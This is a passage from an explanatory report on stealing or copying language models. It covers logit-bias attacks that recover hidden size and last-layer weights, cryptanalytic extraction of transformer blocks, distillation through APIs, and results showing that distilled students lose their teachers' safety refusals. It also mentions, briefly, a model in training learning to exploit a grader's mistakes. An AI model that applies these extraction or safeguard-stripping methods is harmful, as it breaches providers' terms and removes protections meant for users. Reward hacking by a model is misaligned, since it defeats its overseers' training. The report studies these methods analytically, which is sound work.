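| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the full last layer only for ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. Before publishing, they described the attack to every provider they knew to be vulnerable and to several that weren't. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

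Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000, and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the estimate up, the researchers guessed, without confirmation from OpenAI, that the true figure was 4,096.

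Finlayson and colleagues saw the weakness as useful to customers. The set of logits a model can produce works as a signature, so a customer could check whether a provider had quietly changed its model, or whether a company was selling someone else's open model as its own. They argued that providers should leave the feature in place, since knowing the hidden size doesn't help a competitor improve its own model.

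### How much of the model this is

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Meta's later Llama 3 70B has a larger vocabulary, so its last layer has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total.

Nobody can run the model with only its last layer, because the other 98% is missing. The last layer turns a finished hidden vector into scores for tokens, and the earlier layers do nearly all the work of producing that vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but they valued the result as proof that someone could take precise information from a commercial model. However, the hidden size gives a competitor a rough idea of how big the model is. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo used about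 7 billion parameters at a time, because most known models with that hidden size do.

### Work since the restrictions

These attacks mostly no longer work, because they depended on logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that most commercial providers have since removed it and return only the logprob of the token the model chose. However, OpenAI's API still offered logit bias in 2025, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025).

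Ellis and colleagues asked what a customer could still learn from a single logprob. Their method, NightVision, feeds a model strange prompts, such as strings of emoji or Braille, which spread its probability over many possible next tokens. It repeatedly samples the next token for each prompt until the same large set of tokens has appeared for every prompt. This fills in a table of logprobs, and the SVD approach then works much as before. NightVision also estimates the number of layers and the total number of parameters from how long the model takes to start answering.

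On 32 open models, the estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated numbers of layers and parameters were off by about 53%. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. That is a thousand times what Carlini and colleagues paid for the exact hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The method recovers no weights, and its first stage would not work on Claude or GPT-6 Astra because they return no logprobs.

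Where logit bias is still available, it can reveal the actual values of a model's logits. Earlier attacks could recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovered the values themselves by exploiting rounding. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, because the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875. But if a customer adds biases that push them to around 32, the two pairs can round differently, and the model then picks a different token.

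Chen and Gong could recover two exact logits this way in at most 52 queries, seeing only which token the model chose. They then recovered the whole last layer of a small model, 512 × 64 weights, again up to an unknown mixing. The attack works only if the service always picks the top-scoring token and computes the same scores each time. A provider can block it by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

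Other researchers have recovered more than the last layer, but under conditions that no commercial API offers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. The largest block they recovered had 1,049,088 parameters and took between a quarter and half a query per parameter. Even when the block used low-precision 16-bit arithmetic, the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's.

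This is a big advance on the two-layer networks of 2019, but the blocks were artificial and stood alone. The attacker could input any numbers and received the block's full output vector, whereas a real customer can send only tokens and gets back text. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 2.7 million times as many weights as the largest block. Zheng and colleagues also describe another group's November 2026 work, which handled several layers at once, in small artificial models with extremely precise outputs.

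*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, and the 2026 results don't change that. Khilar argues that some weights can't be recovered even with unlimited queries. In a toy model, Khilar could change 87.5% of the weights in one table below the last layer without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them.

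That argument matters less than it might seem, because a copyist can use any set of weights that gives the same output as the original for every input the model can receive. The harder problem is finding one such set for a model with dozens of layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the first layer.

### Taking weights without breaking in

Parameter extraction doesn't fit the usual contrast between stealing weights by hacking and copying behaviour through an API. Carlini and colleagues recovered real weights from ada, apart from the unknown mixing, through an interface that OpenAI had opened to customers. The acts fall into four cases, depending on what the taker gets and how they get it.

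| | By breaking in or misusing inside access | By querying as a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gets weights | Copying the weights file | Parameter extraction |
| Gets only answers | Using a model through a stolen API key | Distillation |

Copying a model's weight file yields every weight, while the best parameter extraction from a commercial model has recovered only one layer of an old model. For now, a company that wants a rival's abilities would do far better to train a student model on the answers the rival's model gives.

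This small category still matters to anyone writing a rule. A ban on taking a model's weights would cover someone who repeated the ada experiment for $4 without permission, even though they hadn't broken into any system. A ban on unauthorised access to computers might not cover that person, but it would cover someone who used a stolen API key and never obtained any weights.

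## Training a rival model on another model's answers

To distill a rival's model, a company starts with a model it already has, either an open-weight model or one it pretrained itself. It then trains that model further on the rival model's answers.

### From prompts to a trained student

The copyist first needs prompts on the subjects the student should learn. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including old maths contests, a Stanford statistics exam and brain-teasers from interviews for trading jobs. A model can also write the prompts. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten questions and answers about facts on Wikipedia. They showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more.

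Next, a program sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. This step is sometimes unnecessary because people have already posted the teacher's answers online. Gudibande and colleagues gathered about 50,000 usable ChatGPT conversations from a single sharing site without using OpenAI's API.

The copyist then filters the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built a training set from its own reasoning model, R1. The company generated several answers to each reasoning question, kept only the correct ones, and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Muennighoff and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They removed any that either of two open models could already answer, then picked 1,000 spread over 50 fields. When they chose 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, the student model did much worse.

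Finally, software trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time, much as in pretraining. For *s1*, this took 26 minutes on 16 H100 data-centre chips.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. In their version, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, both models first soften their probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature T:

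p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 5, the earlier example's logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 52%, 29% and 19% instead of the usual 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so the unlikely answers have more influence on the training. Training then adjusts the student to reduce this loss, in which p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's:

L_full = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

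The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

A customer who receives only text has to use a simpler loss. For an answer made up of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, it is:

L_text = −Σ_t log q(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

At each position, this loss depends only on the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote the 94.7% token, the data doesn't show that the second token was about seven times as likely as the third.

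With enough samples, the customer would lose nothing by training on text alone. A teacher running at a temperature of 1 produces each token in proportion to its probability, so over many answers the text-only loss averages out to the full loss. But the third token would appear only about once in 157 answers, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens at every position. Buying enough answers to every prompt would be far too expensive.

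Hinton and colleagues showed how much a teacher's probabilities can help a student model learn. Their speech-recognition network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly after training on about 700 million examples. When trained on 3% of those examples, it reached 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher's probabilities. The ordinary labels were the correct answers rather than a teacher's samples, so this isn't an exact test of what an API customer loses without the probabilities. In another experiment, they trained a student to read handwritten digits without showing it any 3s. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

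*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that distillation in this original sense isn't possible through today's APIs.

API customers also can't use on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token of it. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student chose, so developers use it with their own models or open-weight ones. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the Qwen3 developers trained small students this way with about a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning needed, and got better results.

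### The teacher as a grader and a source of tasks

When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in February 2026, it described two uses of the model besides collecting answers to imitate.

One was to have Claude grade a student's attempts against a list of criteria, for reinforcement learning. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the student attempts each task several times, and what counts is how far each score r is from the group's average:

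A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If four attempts score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their values of A are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The student learns from the teacher's scores, even though its training data may include none of the teacher's answers. This method is most useful for tasks such as writing a report, where no simple program can check the result.

Grading can take millions of queries. To train R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. It graded them with fixed rules, which cost almost nothing. Lambert (posting as natolambert) argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest closed models are too expensive to use for grading, and that grading by a model is too messy to help much. Similarly, DeepSeek didn't use trained graders for reasoning tasks because the model being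 trained can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. Lambert thinks the grading that Anthropic reported was probably for a small experiment or for starting off an in-house model.

The other use was to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a problem and some way to check the answer. Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that reinforcement learning is short of varied tasks that a model can't cheat on. If they are right, a rival model's tasks could be more useful to someone copying it than its answers.

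### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early imitations of ChatGPT were less capable than they appeared. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

The researchers asked about 70 crowd workers to compare answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. For example, when asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one student gave a tidy overview and a list of differences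 in which everything was wrong.

Starting with a better model improved the students a lot, but adding more imitation data hardly helped. Copying a narrow skill worked much better than copying all of ChatGPT's abilities. After training on the 6,000 Wikipedia-style questions, the students came close to ChatGPT on questions of that type. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of imitating closed models.

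### Students of reasoning models

By 2025, people copying models had stronger base models to start from, and some teacher models included their reasoning in their output. That January, DeepSeek released R1 along with six student models based on the open models Qwen and Llama. It had trained the students on 804,745 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek distilled its own model, so it didn't need permission, but the results showed how well the method could work.

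Muennighoff and colleagues published *s1* in the same month. They trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with answers and reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, which still showed its reasoning at the time. The table compares R1 with models from the Qwen2.5 family, all with 32 billion parameters. AIME is a US maths contest, MATH-500 is a set of 500 contest problems, and GPQA Diamond is a test of PhD-level science.

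| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| s1, after 1,000 Gemini traces | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| R1's 32B student, after about 800,000 samples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

s1 solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (50.0%), up from 8 (26.7%). It solved 17 (56.7%) when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini solved 18 (60.0%).

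Only 53.6% of the Gemini answers in s1's training set were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason through a problem. Training on all 59,000 questions rather than 1,000 brought little further improvement, which suggests that the 1,000 traces mainly taught the model to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. A weaker model has less to draw on, and in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.7% on AIME after training on s1's 1,000 questions, while DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 40.0%.

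DeepSeek's own students also scored higher the larger they were. In its tests, the Qwen students scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME, in order of size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had not trained them with reinforcement learning, but other developers soon did. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one such model, built on the 32B student, scored 79.7%, almost exactly the same as R1.

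### What distillation adds to a strong student

R1's 32B student did far better than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that distillation is the better method. But a later paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), trained several models on the same maths questions by each method and found that reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

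The choice of teacher may explain the difference. DeepSeek's students learned from a model many times their size, while most of those in the later study learned from a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions. The comparison is also limited because Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the combined method on students with more than 3 billion parameters.

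Their results also suggest why it works to distill first and then use reinforcement learning. They measured how often a model solves a problem in one try and how often it solves it at least once in many tries. Reinforcement learning improved the one-try rate more, while distillation improved the many-try rate more. If a student has a 5% chance of solving a problem, it will succeed at least once in 64 independent tries about 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning can reward that success and make it more common. If the chance is zero, reinforcement learning has no success to reward, but copying the teacher's solutions can raise the chance above zero.

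On-policy distillation seems to lack this benefit. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used it on small students and compared their scores in 27 groups of results. No student's single-try score after training exceeded its many-try score before training in any group. The method made students more reliable on problems they could already solve in some tries. A likely reason is that on-policy students learn from their own answers, while students that copy text see solutions they would never have written.

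The student's size also limits how closely it can match its teacher. *Dr. OPD* (2026) found that standard on-policy distillation left a 1.7-billion-parameter student well short of a 4-billion-parameter teacher, but brought 4-billion-parameter students close to the teacher's level or past it.

None of these experiments used a student nearly as strong as the leading Chinese models, so the evidence about those models is mostly the judgement of people who train models. Millidge says that a rival's answers mostly give reinforcement learning a starting point and that the big gains come afterwards, from the student's own attempts. He points to R1-Zero, which had no distilled examples and still went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so he isn't a neutral observer, but DeepSeek's figures support him. DeepSeek first tried the same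 thing with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and failed, which suggests that a weak model needs a teacher more.

Lambert agrees that distillation accounts for a shrinking share of a model's final performance, because developers now do far more reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation still helps a lot when a developer enters a field where it is well behind, such as research-level physics. But the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Interconnects notes that training on some models' answers has unexpectedly made student models worse.

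### Why reasoning traces are valuable

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter student gains from seeing the teacher's working. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after training on answers that included the working, but 31.4% after training on the final results alone. Part of the drop may have come from the student learning to answer without working anything out. Its coding score didn't fall, probably because a finished program already contains most of the method.

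The effect isn't confined to maths. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, from 2026, trained students to carry out tasks on websites.

| What the student saw of the teacher's reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| The first 500 characters of each passage | 31.0% |
| The first 250 characters of each passage | 26.8% |

Students trained on reasoning that broke off partway did worse than those trained on none, perhaps because they learned to stop mid-thought. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) also tried a teacher with a larger thinking budget, but that teacher's student completed only 24.4% of the tasks. This may be because more of the teacher's thinking was hidden, so the student couldn't learn from it.

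Lambert says that copyists get around the API's restrictions to obtain reasoning, and that answers without it would be very hard to train on. Townsend (2026) writes in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that in October 2026 researchers reported a flaw that had let them move OpenAI reasoning traces between models.

### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic says that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. They certainly won't keep its classifiers, which aren't part of the model. A copy could learn to refuse from the original's answers, but only if the training data include enough examples, and someone collecting maths solutions or working code will get few refusals.

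In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (December 2025), Jahan and Sun tested what happens to a model's refusals when it is trained on another model's answers. They sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, an open medical model that they treated as if they could reach it only through an API. They then trained Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They estimated that the whole process cost about $12 and used 16 hours on one chip.

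They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and the original LLaMA-3, and had a safety classifier judge the answers. They repeated the test with 5,000 requests that another model had generated.

| Model | Unsafe answers, 50 requests | Unsafe answers, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 66% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, before distillation | 46% | 47.7% |
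| LLaMA-3 8B, after distillation | 86% | 65.3% |

The difference between the teacher and the student is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 requests. The classifier judged their answers differently on ten requests, and each time it called only the student's answer unsafe. The classifier's verdicts themselves are less convincing. It called 66% of the teacher's answers unsafe, but by another count in the same study the teacher gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the requests, so the classifier must have marked many apparent refusals as unsafe.

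It's also unclear how much the student copied from the teacher. On harmless questions, training lowered the student's similarity to the teacher from 0.50 to 0.42 by one measure and raised it slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35, by another. The student was still most similar to LLaMA-3, the model it started from.

The experiment shows that this training made LLaMA-3 less safe, but not that distillation was the cause. Training on thousands of harmless questions with helpful answers might weaken a model's refusals no matter who wrote the answers. To test this, researchers could train a second copy of LLaMA-3 on human answers to the same questions. If that copy became just as unsafe, the cause would be the narrow range of the training data rather than the use of another model's answers. Researchers could also add the teacher's refusals to the data and see whether the student learned them.

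A copy's safety also depends on what the copyist does next. A company can train its student to refuse harmful requests, as DeepSeek did for R1 with a grader built from 106,000 prompts with safety labels. It can also add its own filters. In DeepSeek's tests with prompts designed to defeat safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the company's separate filter and 4.3% with it. Anyone who downloads R1's weights can run the model without that filter. Anthropic's warning is therefore best supported when the copyist does no safety training or publishes the weights.

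### A distilled student and a stolen copy

| | Distilled student | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Partial, and best on the subjects the prompts covered | Exact |
| Cost | A base model, the teacher's answers and the training | The theft, then machines to run the model |
| When the teacher's owner releases a new model | Collect new answers and train again | Steal again |
| Training skill and chips | A capable training team, and many chips for a leading model | Little skill, but enough chips to run the file |

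Test scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity, so a student that matches its teacher on AIME may still behave quite differently elsewhere.

The answers are cheap. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a customer would pay about $43,000 for as much text as was used to train the models that learned from R1's answers, plus the cost of the rejected answers. A copyist can also download a base model for free, but a company that wants to compete with the best models may have to pay to pretrain its own.

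Distilled models and stolen copies both go out of date. Someone distilling a model through its API can start on a new one as soon as it is on sale. Anthropic says that one of the companies it accused redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Turning the answers into a finished product takes longer, and Lambert thinks that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to affect Moonshot's Kimi K3. A thief has to get past the developer's defences again for each new model. But both a distilled model and a stolen copy keep working if access ends, and a distilled model's owner can improve it with reinforcement learning.

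A copyist most needs its own skill and chips for that further training. According to Interconnects, most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. A thief can skip this training and run the stolen model as it is. A thief with a training team could also use the stolen model as a teacher for on-policy methods that can't be done through an API.

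## How terms of service and threat models class the two

Terms of service class copying by permission. Whether a company may train a student model on answers from another developer's model depends on whose model it is and what terms the company accepted when it opened its account. Security specialists class an act by what the attacker can access, using threat models, which describe who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it.

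### Training a competitor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models' answers for a wide range of business uses, but all three forbid customers to use those answers to build a rival. In its Services Agreement of May 1, 2025, which covers the API, OpenAI forbids business customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI kept the same wording in an edition for US government customers approved on April 30, 2026.

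Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, prohibit customers from accessing Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since March 23, forbid customers to use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services".

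DeepSeek's API terms of January 20, 2025, the month it released R1, let customers use the answers for "training other models (such as model distillation)" (DeepSeek, 2025), but DeepSeek keeps ownership of its models' parameters. The training permission holds even if DeepSeek's general terms conflict with it, because a service's specific terms take priority.

The American companies' terms ban customers from training competing models on the answers they receive, even if the customers own those answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both transfer any rights they have in an answer to the customer, and Google says it won't claim ownership. Anthropic makes its transfer conditional on the customer following the terms, so a customer who breaks the training clause may not own the answers.

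A ban on competing is narrower than a ban on training. A shop that trains a small model on GPT's answers to sort its customers' complaints isn't competing with OpenAI. OpenAI also explicitly allows customers to train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell them, and to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* similarly exempt its own fine-tuning service.

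Anthropic's and Google's terms go further. Anthropic's consumer terms, which ConductAtlas dates to October 8, 2025, forbid people to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read strictly, this covers every model, even one that sorts recipes, but it could also mean that training is just an example of competing, in which case it covers only rival models. Google's terms are clearer but cover less. They forbid all training on any Google Maps data and on answers that Gemini bases on Google Search results.

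None of the three American companies defines "compete" in these clauses, so it is unclear whether many models trained on their outputs are covered. *s1*, for example, was trained on 1,000 reasoning traces from Gemini. Both models solve maths problems, but a small research model is hardly a substitute for a commercial service. A large Chinese developer that sells its own chatbot and API is much more clearly a competitor.

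The clauses also apply at different points. OpenAI restricts how customers use answers, while Anthropic restricts why they access the service. Suppose a company collects answers for a customer-support product and decides two years later to train a rival model on them. OpenAI's clause plainly covers that training. Under Anthropic's, the company could argue that it hadn't accessed Claude to build a competitor, though Anthropic would no doubt disagree.

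All three clauses are broad enough to cover the other uses of a teacher model. A rival that has Claude grade its student model's attempts, or write tasks for reinforcement learning, is still using Claude to train a competing model, even if it never trains directly on Claude's answers.

### Reverse engineering and automated collection

Terms of service cover parameter extraction in separate clauses. OpenAI forbids reverse engineering and defines it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Google forbids attempts to extract or replicate any part of the service and gives "parameter weights" as an example. Anthropic forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" but doesn't mention weights. Working out a model's last layer without permission would breach any of these clauses, even if the person doing it had no plans to compete.

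OpenAI doesn't define "model extraction", and researchers use the term for both parameter extraction and distillation. The training clause covers a competitor either way, but the ambiguity could matter to the shop with the complaint sorter. If "model extraction" includes every attempt to imitate a model's behaviour, training some student models would break the reverse-engineering clause even though they don't compete with OpenAI's.

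These clauses are older than the accusations of 2026. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already had the bans on competing models and extraction attacks. Anthropic's terms for customers on Google's cloud (2024) had the training clause but not today's ban on resale. In May 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbade customers to extract or replicate the underlying models. The current version also covers the underlying data.

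Rules on automated collection depend on how the customer accesses the model. An API exists so that programs can send requests, so banning automation there would make no sense. OpenAI forbids API customers to extract data in ways the service doesn't permit, or to get around its limits on how fast they can send requests. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid people who use ChatGPT in a browser to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Using a script to save 10,000 answers can therefore be ordinary use of the API but a breach of the terms for ChatGPT.

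Google's position is less clear. Its general API terms (Google, 2021), last changed on November 9, 2021, also bind Gemini customers. They forbid customers to build databases from the content an API returns, or to keep permanent copies of it, unless the content's owner or the law allows it. That rule makes sense for maps or videos that belong to somebody else. If it also applied to text Gemini writes, it would forbid even a harmless collection of answers. But Google doesn't claim to own that text, and the Gemini terms take priority where they conflict with the general ones.

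| Terms | Date | Training on answers | Working out weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | May 1, 2025 | No competing models, with two exceptions | Forbidden by name |
| OpenAI, consumer | January 1, 2026 | No competing models | Forbidden, as discovering "underlying components" |
| Anthropic, business | June 17, 2025 | No competing models without approval | Forbidden, as reverse engineering |
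| Anthropic, consumer | October 8, 2025 | Perhaps no models at all | Forbidden, as reverse engineering |
| Google, Gemini API | March 23, 2026 | No competing models, and no training on Search or Maps results | Forbidden by name |
| DeepSeek, API | January 20, 2025 | Allowed | Not mentioned, but DeepSeek owns the parameters |

### Identity, resale and location

A training clause is of little use if the developer doesn't know who its customers are. OpenAI requires accurate account details and forbids customers from sharing logins, reselling access to their accounts, or buying or selling API keys. Google forbids customers to "misrepresent or mask" their identity. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with requests to verify their identity and what they use Claude for, and it bans resale without its approval.

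Resale can be legitimate. OpenAI's agreement covers customers who buy through a reseller, and Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A proxy reseller has no such arrangement with the developer.

All three companies also limit where people can use their models. OpenAI allows access only from the countries and territories on its list and bars anyone on US government restricted-party lists. Google requires customers and the users of their products to be in an available region.

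Since September 5, 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it doesn't serve, such as China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic said some groups had kept using Claude through subsidiaries set up in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gives distillation as one reason for the change.

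The ownership test distinguishes between companies that a location test would treat alike. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese one would be outside Anthropic's terms even if it gave its real name, paid the full price and asked Claude only for help with its accounts. The terms would allow a Singapore company with local owners to do the same.

### Five ways to get a model's answers

People sometimes contrast hacking with "legitimate API use", a phrase that could describe at least five situations. Only one of them, a customer following the terms of service, is fully legitimate.

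| Who gets the answers | What they break | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who follows the terms | Nothing | No |
| A customer who trains a competing model | The training clause | No |
| A customer with a false identity, or a user of a proxy reseller | Rules on identity, resale or location, and perhaps the training clause | Not necessarily |
| A user of a stolen API key | The key owner's security, and perhaps the training clause | Yes, against the key's owner |
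| A buyer of other people's logged conversations | Often no agreement, because the buyer may have none | Not by the buyer, unless the logs were stolen to order |

A customer can distil a model without breaking the terms of service, as with the complaint sorter. DeepSeek's terms let anyone using its API train a direct competitor, and Anthropic could approve a competing project in writing.

A customer who signs up with a real name and a valid card but uses the model's answers to train a rival model has breached the terms of service. The developer knows who the customer is and can close the account. All three American companies reserve the right to suspend service for a breach. Suspension stops the customer from collecting new answers but doesn't affect a model already trained on the old ones.

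The contracts differ on what the developer could then claim. Anthropic limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, apart from certain claims by outsiders, and excludes lost profits. On its face, this means a customer who bought $43,000 worth of answers and trained a rival with them would owe at most $43,000 in damages, though Anthropic could also ask for an order to make the customer stop. OpenAI's terms let it claim lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, and its 12-month cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. A court or arbitrator might not enforce these clauses as written.

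If a customer uses a false identity, the developer may not know whose account to close. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of research by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes a market in which account farms open large numbers of accounts, other firms supply phone numbers to pass the sign-up checks, and brokers create false credentials. Proxy servers then pass on requests from developers in China through accounts that appear to belong to ordinary customers. Claude tokens reportedly sell there for as little as 10% of the normal price.

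Some of the discount comes from free trial credits, student offers and shared subscriptions. Some comes from accounts opened with stolen credit cards, which makes the cardholders victims too. The report relies mostly on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and some of its claims lack independent verification. It is a better guide to how the market works than to its size.

A proxy reseller may serve both a programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with code and a company collecting training data. The model's developer sees both customers' requests coming from the same accounts. The programmer isn't copying the model, but their use still breaks the rules on location and resale. The company's use may also be unauthorised distillation.

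Proxy resellers aren't reliable suppliers of training data either. Some send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one. CISPA, a German security research centre, tested a model that proxies sold as "Gemini-2.5". It scored 37% on a set of medical questions, while Gemini-2.5 scored 83.82% through Google's own API. A company that distils through such a proxy could be paying for Gemini's answers but training on those of a much weaker model.

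Using a stolen API key is an intrusion, but the failure is in the customer's security. The thief has not broken into the developer's systems or come any closer to the weights. The customer will probably get the bill, since Anthropic holds customers responsible for all activity and fees on their accounts, and DeepSeek makes them bear any losses from a leaked key. The developer may be paid in full for the answers used to train the copy.

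Proxy resellers can also record the conversations that pass through them and sell the logs. A buyer may never have had an account with the developer, and so may never have agreed to its training clause. The people who wrote the prompts may not know about the sale, even though the logs can contain their code. It is easier to apply the terms to a seller who is a customer. Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, which seems to cover selling transcripts to a rival developer.

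Some logs are free, like the ChatGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues found on a sharing site. Someone copying a model is less likely to find free logs that cover particular subjects or come from the newest model.

### RAND's threat model

Permission matters much less in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which lists the ways an attacker could get them. The report defines its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights of leading models. Its 38 ways to steal weights include "model extraction" and "model distillation", alongside bribery and exploiting software flaws. However, the report excludes guarding against the misuse of legitimate APIs from its scope.

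These two decisions look inconsistent, because a customer who distils a model against its owner's wishes is misusing a legitimate API. RAND probably had a different kind of misuse in mind, such as asking a model for help with a weapon, which would explain why "mimicry" is in scope. Even so, distillation is an odd item on a list of ways to steal weights, because it trains a student model with its own weights and the customer never obtains the original ones.

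RAND's reasons for focusing on weights don't apply well to distillation. One of them is that a thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. But a company that has collected a million of the model's answers still has to train its own model on them.

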